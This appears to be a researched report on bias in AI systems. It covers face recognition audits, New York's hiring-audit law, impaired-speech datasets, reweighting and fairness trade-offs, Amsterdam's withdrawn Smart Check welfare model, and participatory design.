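Both companies' software estimated age least accurately for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the task that auditors have tested. The gap could also exist because age is harder to estimate, or because the researchers calculated each celebrity's true age from the date when somebody uploaded the photograph, which could be years after it was taken. Clarifai had a smaller gap, but its software estimated only 55% of ages correctly, even with a margin of eight years.

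Problems have persisted in other tasks too. VentureBeat reports that a later University of Maryland study found that face detection services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google failed more often on older, darker-skinned people than on younger, whiter ones. Gender classification products also remain available, despite criticism that they exclude non-binary people. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) audited two of them, from Amazon and Face++.

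### Better averages and withdrawn products

Face recognition has become much more accurate without becoming consistently fairer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the error rate in NIST's test of one-to-one matching fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Between 2018 and 2026, some leading companies greatly reduced the differences between groups, while others made no progress or got worse.

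In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Among the ten most accurate systems in the federation's more recent figures, the rate for West Africans was still, on average, about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Halving every group's error rate leaves this ratio unchanged, so a company can keep rising in an accuracy ranking without reducing the ratio.

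Even a large ratio between groups' error rates affects almost nobody if errors are rare enough, as when people unlock their own phones. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice. But police often search with blurred images, on which errors are more common and harder to measure. Wider use can also produce more false matches in total even as the error rate falls.

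Some harms have shrunk because a company stopped using the software. Twitter abandoned automatic cropping for most image previews after complaints that it favoured White faces, and showed the whole picture instead. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats this as a success for auditing. Twitter could easily do without the feature, but a company whose main product is the software at fault can't give it up so easily.

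### Old datasets in new systems

Developers and researchers often reuse existing datasets because collecting and labelling millions of new examples is expensive. A flaw in a popular dataset can reappear in systems built by teams that have never worked together. A buyer who changes supplier may get the same flaw again, much as job applicants were screened by the same company at several employers.

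Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection of photographs from Yahoo! news stories, was 77.5% male, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Academic researchers generally train face recognition models on photographs of public figures, in collections such as MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million images of about 100,000 people. People who appear often in the news or on celebrity websites are not a random sample of the people police or border agencies will photograph.

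Reuse can also hide a flaw when the dataset serves as a benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare their systems. Suppose a system errs on 1% of men and 5% of women. It would score 98.1% on a test set that is 77.5% male, but 97% on one with equal numbers of women and men. Researchers still have a reason to keep using the first test, because switching would make their results harder to compare with earlier work. Fairness researchers also keep reusing established datasets, such as the file on 1,000 German borrowers.

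It is unclear how much of the remaining bias comes from reused data. Face recognition algorithms developed in the West have done better on White faces, while those developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training data matters, but the federation finds conflicting research on how much. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't trace a fault in a commercial product to a particular dataset.

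### New York's audit law

Publicity works only if someone outside the company can test the system. Job applicants and independent researchers usually can't test hiring software, so New York City made employers responsible for having it audited. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish the results by race and gender, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

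In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. They found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own use meets one of these conditions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties.

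Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has nothing to report. Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 companies as "covered employers", but nobody outside those companies could have known whether the law covered them all.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. Even an accurate ratio above 0.8 may hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as the pooled pymetrics data did.

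Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended on complaints from job seekers, who may not know that software scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

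The city has similar trouble keeping track of its own software. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that this year's official list contained a record number of tools. The record number could reflect better reporting, more tools in use, or both.

Employers have reasonable objections to the audit law. No federal rule protects a company from being sued over results that the city made it publish. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have stopped using hiring software, even without enforcement. Whether this helps or hurts applicants depends on whether the managers who replaced the software make better decisions than it did. This is hard to find out because employers do not have to publish an audit of their managers'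 decisions.

Narrowing employers' discretion would solve one problem but worsen another, because more companies would have to publish results that could be used against them. State bills described by the law firm Fisher Phillips would go further and cover tools even when human managers play the main part in a decision. They would also let applicants sue the companies that develop and sell the software. The city's law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent their tools and have no access to the training data.

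### Delay in Europe and retreat in Washington

The European Union's AI Act goes further, classifying hiring software as high-risk and requiring risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a product goes on sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They therefore cannot yet be the reason for any success or failure in reducing bias.

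The delay has a practical justification, because officials have not finished the standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply. But it leaves applicants without these protections for another 16 months. Even after that, a software maker may struggle to monitor its product for bias, because the employer holds most of the records of who applied and who was shortlisted.

In the United States, the main legal protection against a biased screening tool is the doctrine of disparate impact. A practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. Intent is hard to prove when a model trained on past data makes the recommendation, so a law against only deliberate discrimination would miss most of the cases that audits have found.

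Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made enforcing the disparate impact doctrine a low priority for federal agencies. The order's stated reason is that fear of liability pushes employers to consider race to balance their workforces, and that this conflicts with treating people as individuals. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

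Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and neither step repealed it there, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they would usually need an employer's records to show a pattern, and a federal investigator can demand those records more easily than an individual can. The change also weakens New York City's law, which sets no minimum impact ratio and so relies on other discrimination laws to give a poor result legal consequences.

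### Audits that take the objective as given

Even with better enforcement, auditors could miss harms if they examined only how well a system does its job. The hospital score could have passed such an audit because it accurately predicted cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an organisation turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then makes that choice look neutral. They do not accuse auditors of hiding discrimination on purpose.

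They propose adding a four-question "power test" to existing audits. The last column lists cases from other studies where each question would have mattered.

| Question | What the auditor would check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective and any proxy, and which alternatives they considered | A hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and model, and whether the user can test it or change supplier | A Barcelona job agency that could not see how its search software ranked candidates |
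| Who benefits and who bears the errors? | Who saves money, and who pays for delays, investigations and appeals | UK police searches, whose false matches fell disproportionately on Black women |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can see and correct their data and reach a responsible human | New York applicants, whom an employer must notify but need not offer another form of assessment |

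The first question would probably have been the most useful in the hospital case, because somebody would have had to explain in writing why cost was a good measure of need. But a hospital could have answered that the programme was partly meant to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu do not say which answers should fail the test, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real system.

A critic could also object that managers and elected officials, not auditors, have the authority to decide what a hospital or a police force should aim for. An auditor who overrules them may be less accountable than they are. Ragnedda and Ruiu respond by proposing that affected communities get a formal say in the objective before a system goes into use. The EU's AI Act encourages such participation only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would build the power test into existing assessments instead of creating a new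 regulator. This makes the test cheaper but exposes it to the weaknesses of those assessments. If an employer can decide that New York's audit law does not apply to its software, it can also avoid a power test attached to that law.

Harm can depend heavily on decisions that a test of the software would not cover, such as where a company uses it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in stores in non-White neighbourhoods. Staff confronted innocent customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Even if the software had been equally accurate for every group, most of the false matches would still have occurred in those neighbourhoods, because the company mainly used it there. Federal regulators later banned Rite Aid from using face recognition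 in its stores for five years.

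## Can more data or fairness constraints repair the harm?

A developer who wants to close a gap between groups can collect data from the people the model serves badly, or change how the model learns from the data it already has. Collecting data is more attractive because it need not make the system worse for anyone else. Adding recordings of Black speakers has narrowed gaps in speech recognition, and a larger project has tried the same for people with disabilities.

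### Recordings of impaired speech

Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and strokes can cause dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used to speak. Between 2008 and 2023, the best published speech recognition error rates for dysarthric speech fell by a factor of three, while those for other speakers fell by a factor of five, according to Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*. They attribute part of the difference to a shortage of data. Throughout that period, the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

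Their Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, records people with such conditions and shares the recordings with universities and companies. To test the recordings' value, the researchers compared two versions of a basic speech recogniser: a public one trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and one they trained on 151 hours of the project's recordings of people with Parkinson's. They tested both on 42 other people with Parkinson's, using sentences not in the project's training data. The audiobook version got 36.3% of words wrong and the Parkinson's version 23.7%. The Parkinson's version made a third fewer errors with less than a sixth as much audio, so the kind of speech mattered more than the amount.

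The gap did not close, since the audiobook version got only 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers. After the new training, the error rates for two of the 42 people were still 67% and 93%.

Stronger recognisers and more recordings have reduced errors further. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used recordings of 524 people. The best of 22 teams reached a word error rate of 8.1%, against 17.8% for a version of OpenAI's Whisper that had not been trained on the recordings. About three quarters of the audio came from people with Parkinson's, so the result is weaker evidence about other conditions.

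In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) examined which speakers benefit from extra training. Their company, Eloky, entered the next competition with a public recogniser it had trained further on about 950 hours of the project's recordings. They grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, and measured the share of characters Eloky's recogniser got wrong before and after the extra training.

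| Difficulty for Whisper | Speakers | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the highest error rates benefited most, yet the recogniser still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. These figures cover only sentences absent from the training data. Error rates were much lower on sentences used in training, so a test that reuses them will make the remedy look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only impaired speech, so their results don't show whether the recogniser became worse for everyone else.

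The benefit of more data depends on whose voices the project records, even among people with the same condition. In *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024), training on men's recordings cut errors by 25.9% for men but only 8.6% for women. Training on women's recordings cut errors by 17.8% for women and 13.3% for men.

### What collection costs the people recorded

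The speech project requires a lot of work from its volunteers, who each read or repeat 350 to 400 phrases and answer 50 to 80 open questions. The consent form allows commercial use, forbids researchers to identify anyone, and lets participants withdraw their recordings from future experiments. Collecting the recordings takes time. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's had registered but only 253 had made recordings, mainly because the project turned away people whose speech was within normal limits.

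IBM assembled a million faces much more easily for its data set *Diversity in Faces* (2019), by drawing on a public list of 100 million Flickr photographs whose owners had allowed others to reuse them. IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that the company said the project was for research, not commercial use. But a photographer's licence covers copyright and does not show that the people in the picture consented.

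Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found that IBM's collection included her picture of a friend's family eating ice cream. She told reporters that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all", according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. People had to use a search tool built by NBC News to find out whether IBM had used their pictures, and they had to email the company to remove them. *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page by the research project Exposing.ai, describes a class action in Illinois that sought $1,000 to $5,000 per violation of the state's biometric privacy law.

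Google's contractors asked people to take part but reportedly misled them. *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) describes how workers for the recruitment firm Randstad offered Black people $5 gift cards for playing a "selfie game" on a phone. The phone photographed their faces as they played, and many later said they had not known this. Some workers told the *New York Daily News* that Google managers had instructed them to approach homeless people, who would be less likely to understand the terms or talk to the media. Vice's *Google Is Investigating Why It Trained Facial Recognition on Dark-Skinned Homeless People* cites former workers who said that teams had lied about the project's purpose. Google said it wanted its new phone to unlock equally well for everyone. It suspended the collection and investigated Randstad for breaking its rules on consent.

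The speech project is evidence that developers can fill a gap in the data without deceiving anyone, though more slowly. Its participants also stand to gain directly from better speech recognition. It is less clear that people whose faces are used to train face recognition will benefit, since a more accurate system can be used to support a police search as well as to unlock a phone.

### Giving a small group more weight

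A developer who cannot collect more data can make the existing data count differently. In reweighting, the training algorithm multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so that it pays more attention to some people's examples than others'. Take the earlier model with a single adjustable number θ, whose best value is 0 for a 90% majority and 1 for a 10% minority. If both groups get equal weight, the algorithm minimises

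0.5 × θ² + 0.5 × (θ − 1)²

and settles on θ = 0.5. Each minority example now counts nine times as much as each majority example.

| Minority's weight | θ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equal weights give both groups the same loss but nearly triple the average. In the intermediate row, raising the minority's weight from 10% to 25% cuts its loss by almost a third and barely changes the average, because a small move away from the majority's best value adds little to the majority's loss. A developer can therefore reduce a minority's loss without treating it as half the population.

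Worst-group training repeatedly finds the group with the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce it, rather than fixing the weights in advance. It stops when it cannot lower the highest loss any further. In this example it also ends at θ = 0.5. The two methods differ when one group is harder to predict. Suppose noise adds 0.3 to the minority's loss whatever the value of θ. Equal weights still give θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.55, but worst-group training moves θ to 0.65, where both losses are 0.42. If the noise added 1, θ would move all the way to 1, and the model would be fitted entirely to the minority. Worst-group training therefore works best when the model can reduce the high loss.

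Both methods require data on who belongs to which group, which many datasets don't record. Hashimoto and colleagues, who modelled how users leave when a system serves them badly, proposed a version that protects any group above a chosen size without using data on who belongs to it. However, it may concentrate on people with wrong labels, because their examples also have a high loss.

### One model or several

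The trade-off in the table exists only because the model uses a single θ for both groups. Adding a second parameter or using a separate model for each group avoids it.

Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with less data. Suppose individuals vary around their group's best value with a standard deviation of 3. If the two groups' best values are 1 apart, a separate model serves the minority better than the shared one once the minority has more than 10 examples. If they are only 0.2 apart, the minority needs more than 250 examples, because the shared model is nearly right for them and benefits from everyone's data. Separate models are most useful for a group that differs a lot from the rest and has a reasonable number of examples.

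Someone also has to decide which model to use for whom. Users of dictation software can choose a recogniser for impaired speech themselves. US employers have much less freedom, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. A more flexible shared model avoids that rule only if it can learn how groups differ from features other than group membership, and those features may be proxies for it.

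### Levelling down

A fairness constraint limits how far a model's results may differ between groups. It might require equal selection rates, for example, or equal detection rates. A developer can meet such a constraint by making results worse for one group instead of better for the other. If software detects 90% of cancers in younger patients and 80% in older ones, reducing detection to 80% in younger patients would equalise the rates, but it would harm younger patients without helping older ones.

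Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and object that standard fairness methods permit it because they measure only the gap between groups. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, such as requiring the software to detect at least 88% of cancers in every group. Making any group worse off would not help the algorithm meet this requirement.

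Setting a minimum can also have drawbacks. Software can usually detect more cancers by raising more alarms, but some of the extra alarms will be false. When places are limited, as in the hospital programme that selected patients by predicted cost, raising one group's selection rate must lower another's. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this loss, which no algorithm can avoid, from levelling down, which a better method could avoid.

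Whether levelling down happens in practice seems to depend on the type of data. Earlier studies found it in models for images and text. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as credit and census records, and instead found a transfer from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Methods that narrowed the gap more also tended to take more from the advantaged group.

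A transfer is easier to defend than levelling down because somebody gains from it, and it may only restore what people had lost to a biased model. However, those who lose from a transfer are less likely to accept it. Chen and colleagues therefore tried applying the strongest method only to disadvantaged groups. This left most of the advantaged group's results unchanged and raised the overall selection rate by an average of 0.01 compared with applying the method to everyone. The approach works where an organisation can make a few more favourable decisions. In US hiring, it would probably conflict with the rule against adjusting scores by group. Chen and colleagues also tested it on only five datasets.

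### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a developer with plenty of data and no legal obstacles must decide what to equalise. Suppose a tool checks 100 applications from each of two groups for errors. Half of group A's applications contain errors, and a fifth of group B's do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Applications without errors | 50 | 80 |
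| Of these, flagged | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The tool finds the same share of errors in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be right in either group. Yet an applicant from group A with a correct application is four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B. To match group A's false positive rate of 20%, the tool would have to flag 16 correct applications in group B instead of four, and only half of its flags in that group would then be right.

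Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this is no accident of the numbers. For any group,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the share of the group with errors (the base rate), PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of errors that the tool misses. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same average in both among people without it.

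The proofs rule out perfect equality on every measure at once. A more accurate tool can still narrow several gaps together, so narrowing one does not always widen another. The proofs also take the base rates as given, although part of the difference in those rates between groups may come from where investigators have looked, as in the earlier example of two police districts.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

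Amsterdam had to make these choices for a real system. When somebody there applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model that would select applications for investigation instead of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally.

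Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an earlier scandal in which the national government, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

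The city's data scientists chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to abandon the project, but the city went ahead.

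Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The journalists who carried out the investigation had unusual access to the model and its results. These are the figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
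| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

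To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data by nationality. Among applications that had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. This weakened the link between nationality and the answer the model had to learn, so features that stood in for nationality became less useful for prediction.

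The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the false positive gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The proofs explain why some gap had to remain while base rates differed, but they don't explain why the gap for parents grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had raised the related objection that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

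### What happened in the live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time the results affected the applicants. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

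The cause is uncertain. Lighthouse suggests that the model's threshold for flagging an application was too low. Its reason is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of recipients. A low threshold would better explain why the model flagged too many people than why it flagged the wrong groups. The applicants may also have differed from those in the training data in ways the new weights did not account for.

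Chance could also have contributed to the gaps. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women against 80 men, which gives a *z* of 1.4, below the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would give a *z* of 2.1. Lighthouse does not report whether the pilot's gaps were statistically significant.

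The city's own account is more favourable. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures to settle the disagreement. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as out of use. It still says the model treated most groups more equally than caseworkers did, but that claim describes the analysis before the pilot.

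In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about one more year of testing, but the city council supported the decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

When the city stopped the project, the decisions went back to caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch applicants but had not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". The criticism is fair, but a model that found no more errors than caseworkers did offered little benefit to justify its own risks. The city needed to correct the caseworkers' bias whether or not it used the model.

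### Which methods hold up after deployment

Amsterdam's experience suggests that a repair may fail once the population changes. The hiring vendor's debiasing apparently failed in this way when employers applied its models to real applicants. Recent studies compare methods on stored data, and none seems to have tracked several methods in live use.

Simulation is the nearest substitute for real deployment. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates deployment by changing the groups' shares of two standard datasets without retraining the models. One method in the comparison, Shifty, reports when it cannot find a solution that meets its fairness requirement, which happened in up to five of ten runs at some settings. An organisation might prefer that result to a model that becomes unfair in use. But changing only the groups' shares leaves a fixed model's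 error rate within each group the same, so this kind of test could not have reproduced Amsterdam's reversal, in which those rates changed.

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) argues that developers can predict which repairs will carry over from one problem to another. When two problems were equivalent under its theory, accuracy for the worst-served group differed by less than 3% between them. This may help developers choose a method, provided they can tell in advance how the population will change.

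In speech recognition, Nguyen and colleagues found that many apparent improvements on a panel of 41 speakers did not hold for other speakers, and that some changes with no effect on average made recognition worse for the most severely affected people. They set pass marks in advance and checked each change on speakers they had not used to choose it. Amsterdam could have similarly tested the reweighted model by running it on new applications without acting on the results, as it had with the original model. Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center describes such a trial before the pilot began.

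## Should designers involve excluded groups, or stop designing for a universal user?

Developers who collect more data or reweight it still decide what to build and for whom. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with Smart Check against the advice of welfare recipients. Some critics want developers to study a wider range of users, while others want to give those users power over such decisions. More radical critics say developers should stop relying on any general idea of "the human". Defenders of universal standards reply that minorities are safest when the same rules apply to everyone.

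### Do human-centred design properly

The most optimistic view is that systems fail minorities because teams skip the user research that human-centred design already requires. In *Which Humans?*, a short Computing Research Association paper for policymakers, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) give the example of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. When it launched in 2013, many users found the navigation confusing and the insurance terms unexplained. They suggest that studies with a varied group of applicants could have revealed these problems before launch, and that a human-centred approach could have caught the biases in face recognition before they contributed to wrongful arrests.

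No test supports either claim. The argument depends on test users running into the fault and the team then fixing it. This is plausible for the website, because a confusing menu troubles so many people that even eight participants would probably reveal it. It is less plausible for face recognition, because the people the software misidentifies are not its users.

Better evidence comes from GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier), a method in which developers go through their product step by step while imagining a particular user. One persona, Abi, avoids risk, is less confident with computers than peers, reads everything before acting and prefers to learn by following a set process. Another, Tim, is the opposite. Abi's traits are more common among women, but a team can give the persona any gender. At each step the team asks whether Abi would take the intended action and would know that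 it had worked. If the answer is "no" or "maybe" because of one of Abi's traits, the team records an "inclusivity bug".

*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) followed three teams that used the method on a game-playing AI, a frost-warning tool for vineyards and an irrigation dashboard. The teams found 83 bugs and fixed 47. In the most common kind (27 bugs), the teams expected Abi to have trouble interpreting the AI's output. No team using the original method considered that Abi might not believe the AI. Two teams did so only after the researchers added a question about it. A member of the frost-warning team said, "The assumption is that you believe me."

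The 83 bugs are the developers' guesses about what would trouble Abi, an imaginary person. All three teams chose Abi and none repeated the exercise with Tim, so some of the bugs might affect everyone equally.

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested the game team's fixes on 69 people with no AI training. They hoped for a "curb-cut effect", in which a change made for one group also helps others, as pavement ramps built for wheelchair users help people with prams. Participants watched two AI players compete at an enlarged form of noughts and crosses, with 34 seeing the original explanations and 35 the revised ones. The people who saw the revised ones understood the AI's reasoning better, and the gap between women's and men's understanding was 45% smaller.

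However, the revised explanations did not help people predict the AI's next move. Hamid and colleagues write that the fixes appear to have made predictions worse, while Anderson and colleagues describe the same result as no significant difference. This test of inclusive design also relied on a convenience sample recruited through one university's mailing lists and flyers, and 52 of the 69 participants were students.

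The experiment shows that thinking about neglected users can improve an interface, but many of the harms in earlier cases had causes outside the interface. No legend or tooltip would have changed the hospital score's target from cost to illness. The developers could also leave bugs unfixed, and did so with 36 of the 83. Mihalcea and colleagues seem to recognise this limit, because they also want teams to start from a social problem without assuming AI is the solution, and funders to judge research proposals on community leadership.

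### Give affected people control

The design justice movement would make such leadership the rule. Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) sets out ten principles that a network of designers and community organisers released in 2018. The principles put a design's effect on a community above the designer's intentions and treat the designer as a facilitator instead of an expert. They also call for communities to lead and control the outcome, and for designers to look for what already works locally before proposing anything new, which may mean building nothing.

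There are two reasons to hand over control, and they need different kinds of support. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call them instrumental and normative. The instrumental reason is that people who live with a system know things about it that developers don't, so involving them will improve it. The normative reason is that people should have a say in what affects them, whether or not this improves the product.

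Companies have often involved users only to make better products. Participatory design, in which affected people share in the decisions, goes back to the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use at work. Large US corporations also adopted it for office products in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the corporations' approach produced better products but was very unlikely to empower participants.

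Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, see the same risk in AI. They point out that millions of people already participate in machine learning by labelling images, correcting errors or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Much of this work is unpaid, and many of the people doing it never agreed to it. They distinguish it from short-term consultation and from participation as justice, a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. They warn against "participation-washing", in which talk of involvement hides exploitation or a lack of real influence. Their remedies include asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying them for their work. They doubt that a company under pressure to make a profit can achieve participation as justice.

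Two reviews show how much influence participants have had. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects from public documents.

| What participants helped to shape | Delgado and colleagues, 80 projects | Mushkani, 131 projects |
|---|---|---|
| The problem or the system's purpose | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
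| The model | 8 (10%) | 16 in training (12%), 9 in development (7%) |
| The interface or design | 80 (100%) | 24 (18%) |

The reviews differ so much on the first row mainly because they collected different things. Mushkani included a project only if documents showed how affected people could influence decisions, and many of the projects are community-led or concern public oversight. As Mushkani acknowledges, the 65% therefore does not mean that most participatory projects let people define the problem. The searches were also mostly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. Still, both reviews found that participants rarely influence the model itself.

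In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leaders chose who took part. Only three projects involved community members throughout. Of the 68 that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. No project let participants rule out AI, but this is partly because of how the researchers chose the papers. If residents persuade a team not to use AI, the team is unlikely to publish a paper on participatory AI design.

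The people with the most at stake may be the least likely to take part. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) found 24 papers that involved people who use an AI system to make decisions, such as caseworkers, but only 14 that involved the people those decisions are about.

Lack of time explains some of this. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," an industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues, adding that this was better than nothing. The researcher also objected that people who joined in every decision would no longer "have a life to live". The critics don't ask for that much, but involvement does take time, and poor people and carers often have little to spare.

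### When people changed or stopped a system

Participants have sometimes influenced how a system works. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients got some features removed from Smart Check. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described a social welfare project in which selected participants trained models to make allocation decisions on their behalf, because nobody could vote on a hundred decisions a day. This gave the participants continuing influence over the results. But the team had started with the people it could easily contact, and the interviewee regretted leaving out some of the people the project was meant to benefit.

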